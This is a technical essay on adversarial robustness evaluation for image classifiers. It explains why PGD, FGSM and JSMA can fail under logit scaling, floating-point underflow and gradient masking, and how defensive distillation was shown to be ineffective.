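Their main evidence came from restarting PGD many times. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image on a given network were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. The loss seemed to have many separate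 peaks of similar height, so it hardly mattered which one a run reached.

The other evidence was that PGD-trained networks resisted attacks besides ordinary PGD. When the team ran PGD on a different loss, accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than under ordinary PGD. Accuracy was higher still under transfer attacks from separately trained copies, at least 95.7% and 64.2%. If the networks' own gradients had been useless, one might have expected the transfer attacks to lower accuracy more than the white-box ones.

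So the conclusion is plausible for the networks they tested. They presented it as a conjecture, though, and acknowledged that isolated and much higher maxima might exist. Random restarts are a poor way to find such maxima in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches a much higher peak only if 20 particular pixels of an MNIST digit all start in the upper halves of their ranges. About one starting point in a million meets that condition, so 100,000 restarts would miss the peak 91% of the time. Five images per benchmark is also a small sample. If one image in five behaved differently, a random sample of five would include no such images about a third of the time.

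PGD runs from different starting points can reach similar losses but different predictions. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. So for at least 2.5% of the digits, some starting points led to an adversarial example and others did not. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether the attack succeeds.

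### When every run fails in the same way

Tightly clustered losses could also mean that every run is stuck in the same way. If the loss is nearly constant throughout the ball, all 100,000 runs will end with nearly the same loss, whether or not the ball contains adversarial examples. This can't explain the results on the ordinary networks in the 2017 experiments, where the loss rose a long way and PGD made the networks misclassify nearly every image. On a PGD-trained network, the final losses were low and clustered. A robust network would produce this pattern, but so would a network whose loss is a poor guide for the attack, and the two can't be distinguished from the restarts alone.

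Two comparisons by Doldo and colleagues show that agreement between PGD runs can be weak evidence of robustness. On seven defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, restarting PGD from a random point whenever it began to cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. They also compared their single-run results with those of RobustBench, a public benchmark that uses an ensemble of different attacks. On ImageNet, all but one of their figures were within 1 point of the benchmark's, but on CIFAR-100 they reported only that the figures were within 7 points. PGD was therefore a good approximation for most of these ImageNet classifiers. On CIFAR-100, other attacks succeeded on images where PGD would probably have failed however often it restarted.

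Even two first-order attacks with the same number and size of steps can give very different results. Kurakin and colleagues ran the basic iterative method on an undefended ImageNet model with a budget of 8, and the model still classified 26.4% of the images correctly. The version that targets the least likely class reduced this to the 1.8% mentioned earlier. Both attacks started from the unmodified image and took the same steps, so the difference came from the loss. The untargeted attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 24.6% of the images. Random starts might have found some of them, but an evaluation with the untargeted attack alone would have made an undefended model look partly robust.

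The conjecture is also based on evidence from ordinary and PGD-trained neural networks, and there is no reason to extend it to models built or trained in a way that makes the loss misleading. Rajhans and Khawarev tested an extreme case, a classifier of phishing links made of decision trees. Its output is constant within regions of inputs and jumps between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Its accuracy, averaged over the budgets, was 98% under an attack that estimates the gradient and takes signed steps, but 36% under one that makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

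Even the PGD-trained MNIST network may look more robust than it is outside its training budget. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these worked as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. This gives real protection under the max-norm budget of 0.3, because an attacker cannot brighten a black pixel enough to cross the threshold. The network's quite good accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5, where the changes can be large enough to confuse people, is less convincing. An L2 attacker could brighten about 30 pixels by 0.8 each, which may well be enough to cross the threshold. But the gradient for a pixel below the threshold is zero, so PGD gets no indication that brightening it would help.

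Later papers sometimes omit the qualifications. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to alter the images given to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. They summarise the 2017 argument as a claim that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation within the threat model. This is stronger than the original conjecture, which compared PGD only with other first-order attacks and allowed for peaks that none of them find.

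### What the path of an attack reveals

If the final loss is hard to interpret, the steps that led to it might be more informative. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, recorded every step of PGD on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing images. One network was trained on unmodified images and two on a mixture of unmodified images and PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. All the attacks used 20 steps of ε/4, so the study does not test how the step size or the number of steps affects the result.

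Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, and similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the first network's accuracy was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%. The study concludes that the loss curve is not a reliable measure of robustness. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the loss curves came from the smaller budget, where similar losses are unsurprising given the similar accuracies. A fair test would compare losses and accuracies at the same budget.

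The direction of the gradient is more informative here, because it differed between the networks even at the smaller budget. At the start of the attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. The second network's gradient therefore changed direction much more between steps, yet that network was slightly more accurate at the smaller budget and far more accurate at the larger one. A steady gradient is evidently not necessary for robustness, at least in networks this small.

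The study found that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks most clearly. The undefended network usually failed at the first step, while the network trained with the larger budget classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure is closely tied to robust accuracy, which counts the images that never fail. Both measures share a weakness, since some images may survive only because the gradient is useless.

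## How a flat output misleads an attack that follows gradients

Multiplying a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't correct any of its mistakes, but it can make the classifier look much more robust. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy under PGD changed clearly as the logit scale went from 0.001 to 1,000.

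A classifier with two inputs and three classes is small enough to show why. The true class y has a constant logit, and the logits of the wrong classes a and b depend on the inputs x₁ and x₂:

z_y = 0

z_a = −3 + 5x₁ − 2x₂

z_b = −4 − x₁ + 3x₂

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the logits are 0, −3 and −4, so the classifier is correct with a margin of 3. With a budget of 0.5, each input can range from −0.5 to 0.5. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the full budget, written (+, −), gives z_a = −3 + 2.5 + 1 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the classifier now predicts a, and the starting point is vulnerable. The adversarial examples fill a small triangle at that corner, covering 1.25% of the allowed square. The classifier never predicts b in the square, because z_b never exceeds −2.

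### Rescaling leaves every adversarial example in place

If z_j(x′) > z_k(x′) at some input x′, then s·z_j(x′) > s·z_k(x′) for any positive logit scale s. Scaling the logits therefore doesn't change the prediction at any input, including any altered image an attacker could make.

The set of allowed inputs does not depend on s either, so the rescaled classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples and worst-case accuracy as the original. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds that shifting all the logits by the same constant changes nothing either, and proves that the attack it introduces gives the same result when the logits are rescaled or shifted, which is not guaranteed for PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

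If PGD measures a robust accuracy of 70% at one scale and 40% at another, it missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images at the first scale. The true robust accuracy of both versions is at most 40%. An attacker can also compute the altered image at whichever scale works best for the attack and then give it to the original classifier, which will make the same mistake.

### The scale enters the gradient in two places

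With logit scale s, the probability of class j is e^(s·z_j) divided by the sum of e^(s·z_k) over all classes k. The cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y. Dividing the top and bottom of p_y by e^(s·z_y) gives

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(s(z_j − z_y))),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes j. When one differentiates this with respect to the input, each term of the sum contributes s · e^(s(z_j − z_y)) · ∇(z_j − z_y), divided by the whole bracket. But e^(s(z_j − z_y)) divided by the bracket is just p_j, so

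∇L = s · Σ p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y).

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for s = 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also includes the scale explicitly.

The vector ∇(z_j − z_y) points in the direction in which class j gains on the true class fastest, and it does not depend on s. The scale s multiplies the sum and also appears inside the probabilities p_j.

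A small gradient should not stop FGSM or PGD, because the gradient's length does not affect their steps unless it is exactly zero. It does cause problems for some other attacks. The 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the perturbation, so the weight has to suit the length of the gradient. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that with cross-entropy the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single weight works well along the whole path between them. FGSM and PGD avoid this difficulty, so it is puzzling that flattening the outputs stops them.

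It can do so in three ways. The gradient can round to exactly zero, the probabilities can turn it in the wrong direction, or the loss can have local maxima and plateaus where the attack gets stuck. The small classifier shows all of these except the plateaus:

| Logit scale s | P(y), P(a), P(b) at the start | Gradient at the start | FGSM | PGD from (0, 0), small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.341, 0.331, 0.328 | (0.013, 0.003) | (+, +), fails | Fails |
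| 0.2 | 0.500, 0.275, 0.225 | (0.230, 0.025) | (+, +), fails | Fails |
| 0.3 | 0.586, 0.238, 0.176 | (0.304, 0.016) | (+, +), fails | Succeeds |
| 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | (0.216, −0.042) | (+, −), succeeds | Succeeds |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | No change, fails | Fails |

The gradient is longer at s = 0.3 than at s = 1, but FGSM fails at 0.3 and succeeds at 1.

### Near-uniform and saturated outputs

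People use the word "flat" for two opposite states. At s = 0.01 the three probabilities are nearly equal, and the loss is close to ln 3, or 1.099, throughout the square. At s = 100 the output at the starting point is saturated, with practically all the probability on the true class and a loss of practically zero. Both classifiers predict the same class for any given input, although the probabilities suggest low confidence at s = 0.01 and high confidence at s = 100.

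Either state can mislead an evaluation. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) tested methods for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Several methods that normalise or rescale the classifier had impressive accuracy under PGD but only ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of different attacks. The paper attributes the difference to PGD's sensitivity to both stretched and compressed logits. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they attacked text classifiers by changing words or letters. Accuracy under attack rose sharply when they made a model extremely confident, and usually rose somewhat when they made it extremely unconfident.

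In both states, the flatness can come entirely from the softmax while the logits keep their slope. Carlini and Wagner gradually moved 1,000 test images from each of two benchmarks towards adversarial examples. The target class's logit changed almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly level at both ends. An attack that starts on a level part has little loss gradient to follow, even though it could follow the slope of the logits instead.

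### Rounding to zero

At s = 100, the scaled logits at the starting point are 0, −300 and −400. The probability of class a is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, and that of class b is smaller still. Both are too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores them as zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign. FGSM therefore returns the input unchanged, and a PGD run that starts there never moves.

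One can work out when this happens from the scaled margin M, which is s times the margin. Suppose a single wrong class has nearly all of the remaining probability. Dividing by the largest exponential, as software normally does, makes the true class's probability 1/(1 + e^(−M)) and the wrong class's about e^(−M). Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²³ apart. The computer therefore rounds 1 + e^(−M) to 1 once e^(−M) falls below half that gap, at M = 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and anything below half of it becomes zero, which happens at M = 150 ln 2, or about 104. The same calculation gives the thresholds for other formats:

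| Number format | True class's probability rounds to 1 at | Wrong class's probability rounds to 0 at |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | M ≈ 7.6 | M ≈ 17.3 |
| 32-bit | M ≈ 16.6 | M ≈ 104 |
| 64-bit | M ≈ 36.7 | M ≈ 745 |

Some hardware treats the very smallest numbers as zero to save time, which lowers the 32-bit threshold of 104 to about 87.

When the true class's logit leads by between 16.6 and 104, a 32-bit gradient is incomplete but not zero. In Croce and Hein's form of the formula, the gradient of the true class's logit is multiplied by p_y − 1, and the gradient of each wrong class's logit by p_j. Once p_y rounds to 1, the true class's term is zero, so the attack still follows the terms that raise the wrong classes' logits but not the one that lowers the true class's. This can change the attack's direction in a real network, though not in the small classifier, where the true logit is constant.

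Random starts help in the example. At s = 100, the gradient is nonzero only where the scaled margin is below about 104, which means z_a is above −1.04. This region covers about 12% of the allowed square. From any point in it, the gradient is a multiple of (5, −2), and PGD reaches the adversarial corner. At least one of twenty random starts would therefore succeed about 92% of the time. For images the odds are usually worse, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out and barely move the margin. Higher precision is a more reliable remedy here. 64-bit numbers can represent e⁻³⁰⁰, so FGSM takes the step (+, −) and succeeds.

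Croce and Hein found such a case in a CIFAR-10 model that other researchers had published as a defence in 2019. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero on correctly classified images, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and reran the same 100-step attack, the measured accuracy fell a long way. In Yu and colleagues' results for this defence, PGD with plain cross-entropy left an accuracy of 79.12%, while a version that rescales the logits before each step left 40.12%. Defensive distillation, which trains a network in a way that makes its logits about 100 times larger, produces zero gradients for the same reason.

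Yu and colleagues also attribute smaller discrepancies to floating-point errors. On the 14 other defended CIFAR-10 models they attacked under the max-norm, rescaling the logits lowered the measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Rounding probably doesn't explain most of this drop. Their analysis assumes a fixed absolute error of 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. That assumption suits the difference p_y − 1, but the small probabilities of the wrong classes keep about seven significant digits until they approach the underflow threshold. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong class counts in the gradient, which can improve an attack even in exact arithmetic.

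Rounding can matter even when the model is ordinary. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four undefended ImageNet networks with FGSM, PGD and their L2 versions, varying only the number of images per batch. Common software averages the loss over a batch, so each image's gradient in a batch of 128 is 128 times smaller than it would be alone. This scaling would not affect the attack in exact arithmetic, but the success rate of L2 PGD against one of the networks, InceptionV3, fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect, and using 16-bit numbers weakened the attacks at every batch size.

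All of Redgrave and Crum's batch sizes were powers of two. Dividing a binary number by a power of two loses no precision until the result is too small to store properly, so the likely cause is underflow, which fits their explanation of vanishing gradients. The effect was much stronger under L2 budgets than under the max-norm, possibly because the L2 version squares each entry to compute the length of the gradient, and the square of 10⁻²³ is too small for a 32-bit number.

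### A changed direction

At s = 0.01, the gradient is small but far above the underflow threshold, so higher precision does not help the attack. The problem is the gradient's direction, which depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. For two wrong classes j and k, the ratio p_j/p_k is e^(s(z_j − z_k)). When s is large, the wrong class with the highest logit has nearly all the weight. As s approaches zero, the weights become equal, and the gradient points towards raising the average wrong logit relative to the true one. With 1,000 classes, the class most likely to overtake the true one then has no more influence on the gradient than any of the 998 other wrong classes.

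In the small classifier, ∇(z_a − z_y) is (5, −2) and ∇(z_b − z_y) is (−1, 3). The attacker must lower x₂ to reach class a but raise it to favour class b. The gradient's second entry is s(−2p_a + 3p_b), which is negative only if p_b/p_a is below two thirds. This ratio is e^(−s) at the starting point, so FGSM lowers x₂ only when s is above ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At s = 0.01 the two classes have almost equal weight, so their directions add up to roughly (4, 1) and FGSM moves the input to (0.5, 0.5). The logits there are 0, −1.5 and −3, so the classifier is still right.

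PGD sometimes corrects the mistake. At s = 0.3 with steps of 0.1, it also begins by raising both inputs. This brings class a closer to the true class and increases a's weight relative to b's. At (0.4, 0.4) the second entry of the gradient becomes negative, so PGD starts lowering x₂ and reaches an adversarial example on the eleventh step.

At s = 0.01 this doesn't happen, because p_b/p_a stays between 0.93 and 1.05 throughout the square. The gradient has the signs (+, +) everywhere, and every run that continues long enough ends at the same wrong corner as FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* describes a failure of this sort, in which the iterative attack degenerates into a single-step one. With small steps, about 3% of randomly started runs still succeed by luck, because they pass through the adversarial triangle on their way to that corner, but this would be far rarer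 in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Even a perfect search for the highest loss would fail at this scale. The loss is 1.084 at (0.5, 0.5), where the classifier is right, and only 1.081 at (0.5, −0.5), where it is wrong. Moving from the first corner to the second raises the probability of class a but lowers that of class b by more, so the true class becomes slightly more probable. Below a scale of about 0.10, the point with the highest loss in the square is no longer an adversarial example. The attack is then maximising the wrong quantity, and more steps or restarts guided by the loss do not fix that.

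The example is more extreme than most real networks because its true logit is constant. In a real network, the attacker can usually lower the true class's logit too, which helps every wrong class. Equal weights then give a worse direction, but still a useful one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a moderate effect in a form of adversarial training that gives some images more weight than others. Multiplying the logits by 10 while computing the attack lowered the measured robust accuracy by about 11%, although the classifier itself was unchanged.

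With only two classes, the direction cannot change in this way, because the gradient has a single term, whose signs match those of ∇(z_j − z_y) at every scale. Rescaling can then stop FGSM and PGD only through the limits of computer arithmetic.

### Local maxima and plateaus

PGD also fails from the starting point at s = 0.2, but for a different reason. The loss is highest at the adversarial corner, at 0.878, but (0.5, 0.5) is a local maximum with a loss of 0.828. Any small allowed change from there lowers the loss, so PGD stays there once it arrives from the starting point. About 40% of random starts lead to the adversarial corner instead, so a few restarts would probably be enough. So would multiplying the logits by 5, which brings the scale back to 1 and removes the local maximum at (0.5, 0.5).

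Training can create obstacles that are harder to remove. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined one-step adversarial training with label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class less than all of the probability. With strong smoothing, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under PGD rose from zero to about 75%. They argue that the loss had become smooth only close to the training images and that adversarial examples still existed further out. They consider this a different kind of gradient masking from the usual broken, random or vanishing gradients.

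A plateau in the logits themselves is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Suppose an attacker can raise one input value by up to 0.2, and the margin stays at 1 until the change reaches 0.1. The margin then falls by 20 per unit of change, reaching zero at 0.15, and the classifier errs beyond that point. The gradient at the original input is zero because the logits don't change there, so rescaling them or using a more precise number format won't help. The brightness threshold in the first layer of the PGD-trained MNIST network can have a similar effect on black pixels. An attacker has to start beyond the plateau or use something other than the local gradient.

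### When flatness is real robustness

Some classifiers change their outputs little under attack because they really are robust. To distinguish them from the others, one needs a quantity that rescaling cannot improve. Let m be the margin. As with logistic regression, a change within the budget ε lowers m by at most about ε‖∇m‖₁, so the smallest budget that can bring the margin to zero is about

m / ‖∇m‖₁.

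Multiplying the logits by s multiplies both the margin and its gradient by s, so the ratio of the margin to the gradient's L1 norm stays the same. In the small classifier, the margin over class a is 3 and its gradient has an L1 norm of 5 + 2 = 7, so the ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is below the budget of 0.5, so an attack can reach class a. For class b, the ratio is 4/4 = 1, which is above the budget, so an attack cannot reach it. With linear logits, the smallest ratio over the wrong classes is exactly the budget at which the classifier begins to err. That ratio is about 0.43 at all five scales in the table, even though the probability of the true class ranges from 0.341 to 1.

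To become more robust, a linear classifier must change the relative sizes of its weights. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) derives the best weights for an artificial two-class problem in which each input feature averages μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus random noise. The most accurate classifier on unmodified data uses every feature that carries information. The most robust one reduces the weight of each feature and gives none to those whose average is smaller in size than the attacker's budget, because the attacker could reverse them.

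Suppose a classifier has one strong input with an average of 1 and 100 weak inputs with averages of 0.1. Each input has noise of standard deviation 1, and the attack budget is 0.2. The best weights for unmodified data are 1 for the strong input and 0.1 for each weak one. According to Goibert and Dohmatob's formulas, a classifier with these weights is right 92% of the time on unmodified data and 44% under the worst allowed attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 84% of the time on unmodified data and 79% under the worst allowed attack. Multiplying all of either classifier's weights by 100 or by 0.01 changes none of these figures.

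For a neural network, the ratio is only a local estimate. In the plateau example, the margin's gradient is zero at the original input, so the ratio is infinite even though a change of just over 0.15 causes an error. A defence can therefore use gradient masking to inflate the ratio, by making the logits flat immediately around each test image.

A guarantee needs a bound on the margin's gradient throughout the allowed region. If the gradient's L1 norm is at most K everywhere in the ball, a change of up to ε lowers the margin by at most Kε, so the prediction is safe whenever the margin is larger than Kε. This holds for any attack, including those that don't use gradients. In the plateau example, K is 20 and the margin is 1, so the bound guarantees safety for budgets below 0.05. This limit is conservative, since the first errors lie just beyond 0.15. A low K is not enough by itself. Dividing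 the logits by 10 reduces K to 2 but also reduces the margin to 0.1, so the guaranteed budget is still 0.05.

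## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the first well-known defence whose apparent robustness came from saturated outputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. By the end of 2016, two groups had found ways around it, including one with Papernot and McDaniel as members.

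Ordinary distillation is a way to compress a network: a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns. The defensive version keeps the network the same size and works as follows:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on all the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities.
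3. Train a second network of the same shape at temperature T, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new images.

### Why it was supposed to work

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons. One was that probabilities carry more information than ordinary labels. If a 7 is written so badly that it looks like a 1, its ordinary label is still just "7". A teacher might give 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, from which the second network can learn that the two digits can look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this to keep the network from fitting individual images too tightly. But they noted that the training loss is lowest when the second network copies the teacher exactly, so the improvement would have to come from training that falls short of an exact copy.

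The other reason was smoothness, since raising T makes the probabilities respond less to changes in the input if the logits stay the same. Papernot and colleagues suggested that training at a high temperature builds this low sensitivity into the weights, so that it remains when T goes back to 1. They called this an intuition that needed further analysis. Its weak point is that it assumes the logits stay the same, but training changes them.

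### The claimed results

The test used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It could change at most 112 input values, which is one seventh of an MNIST image. For each benchmark, the team took 100 test images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network:

| Network | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
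|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 20, the defence changed accuracy on unmodified images only slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness as the average share of the input that an attacker must change. On MNIST, this estimate rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. But they measured it with the same attack, so a defence that merely hinders the attack would also raise the estimate.

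One of their measurements now looks like a sign of gradient masking. The average gradient entry was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. The team took this as evidence of a smoother model, but they computed in 32-bit numbers, so many of these gradients had probably rounded to exactly zero.

They did warn that the defence might be vulnerable to other attacks, including FGSM. But they argued that it would not start an arms race, since even an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

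### Training at T and running at 1

Suppose the teacher gives the cat photograph from earlier probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for fox. A network at T = 1 can match these with logits of 2, 1 and −1. A network trained at T = 100 must learn logits of 200, 100 and −100 to produce the same probabilities, because the softmax divides the logits by 100 first. When the temperature drops to 1, dog gets a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and fox gets e⁻³⁰⁰. The output is saturated, and the gradient of the loss is tiny or zero.

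Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the logits grow in this way. On MNIST, the sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

The last step of the procedure only rescales the logits, so any real gain in robustness must already exist at T = 100, where an attacker has usable gradients.

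The original results suggested that temperature mattered more than the extra information in the labels. Distillation at T = 1 also uses the teacher's probabilities, yet JSMA still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST. Papernot and colleagues also tried label smoothing, with 0.9 for the correct class and equal small values for the others, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the network learned something from the teacher's probabilities that it did not learn from smoothed labels. A simpler explanation is that label smoothing, unlike distillation at T = 100, doesn't multiply the logits by 100.

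### Repairing the pixel-choosing attack

Unlike FGSM and PGD, which change every pixel a little, JSMA repeatedly picks a pair of pixels and sets them fully on or off, until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit. In its original form, it uses the gradients of the logits to estimate how much changing each pair would raise the target's logit (α) and all the other logits together (β). It considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the one with the largest −αβ.

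Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had attacked distilled networks using the softmax probabilities in place of the logits. That version of the attack fails because the probabilities are saturated. The logit version also fails, even though its gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the attack treating all logits as equally important. It rejects a change that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same change raises another class's logit by 15, even if that other class would still have no chance of being predicted. They argued that larger logits make this flaw worse.

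This explanation is incomplete. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both α and β by 100, so the attack would still choose the same pixels. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to one another.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product with the difference α − β and chose one pixel at a time. Since the ten probabilities sum to one, any rise in the target's probability equals the combined fall in the others, so the new rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

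Distillation at T = 100 did not protect an MNIST network from the repaired attack, which reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% by Carlini and Wagner's count. On an undistilled network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned their changes to the attack against distilled networks, so this difference does not show that distillation made the network weaker. The original JSMA's 95.89% success rate on an undistilled network is probably a better comparison, though it comes from a different implementation.

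### What happened to gradient-sign attacks

The repaired JSMA did not show whether distillation stops attacks that change every pixel. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation stops FGSM. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, distillation at T = 100 reduced FGSM's success rate from 88.03% of images to less than 1.5%.

In their later paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM initially fails because the gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix this, and it does make the 2013 optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues work. But FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. They gave no figures for this test and cited Papernot and McDaniel's report in support. One possible reason is that the loss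 is too curved for a single step to work, even at a sensible scale.

They also listed the iterative gradient-sign attack, the forerunner of PGD, among the earlier attacks that distillation stopped. However, they did not report how well it works after the logits are divided by T, so their paper does not show whether a rescaled PGD would have worked.

It does settle whether adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each way of measuring the change: the number of altered pixels, the L2 length and the max-norm. All three work on differences between logits, which do not saturate. They reached their targets on 100% of the images, with and without distillation at T = 100. These are the average sizes of the changes they needed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

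| Benchmark and measure | Target | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-norm | Random | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, max-norm | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm | Random | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| MNIST, L2 | Random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Random | 0.33 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, even the hardest target needed an average change of only 0.25, within the budget of 0.3 at which distillation looked almost perfect against FGSM. The average does not give the share of images that needed a change below 0.3, but that share must be far above 1.5%.

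Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This fits their MNIST results better than their CIFAR-10 results, where the changes needed to fool the distilled network were nearly twice as large as for the undistilled one. Some of that difference may be real robustness, or the attack may have been less efficient on the distilled network. Even so, the CIFAR-10 change of 0.023 is below the common budget of 8/255.

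They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST with T from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as T rose, as in the original paper. But the average change that their L2 attack needed was unrelated to T, with a correlation of −0.05, so higher temperatures made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original images.

JSMA failed on the logits of distilled networks until Carlini and Wagner changed its rule for choosing pixels, and FGSM failed even with rescaled logits. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) simplifies this history when it states that the same attacks recover a success rate of almost 100% when applied to the logits. The paper's own experiment provides more useful evidence, since FGSM failed on distilled networks but an attack that uses only the predicted class succeeded.

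### Attacking through a substitute

Papernot and several of his co-authors had another way to defeat their own defence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), they described a transfer attack that needs neither the target's weights nor its training data. The attacker can only submit images and see the predicted classes. The attack trains a substitute network in rounds:

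1. Collect a small set of typical images, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Ask the target to classify them, and train the substitute on its answers.
3. Make a new copy of each image by taking a small signed step along the gradient of the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned.
4. Add the copies to the set and go back to line 2.

The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the attacker learns more about the target's decision boundaries by querying it with them than with random noise. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the altered images to the target. With 6,400 queries, the team made a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassify 84.24% of the altered images.

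They then tried the attack on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature. The substitute learns only from predicted classes, which do not depend on the temperature, so its gradients remain usable.

Carlini and Wagner also transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one. They built each example so that the ordinary network's logit for the target class exceeded every other logit by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of 20, nearly all the examples also fooled a second ordinary network. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, since all the examples fooled the distilled network once the margin reached 40.

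### The origin of "gradient masking"

The term "gradient masking" comes from the substitute-model paper. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey from November 2016, already credits the paper with it. Papernot and colleagues used the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their first example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar stored example and so has no useful gradient. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not remove them, and that an attacker can find them by other means.

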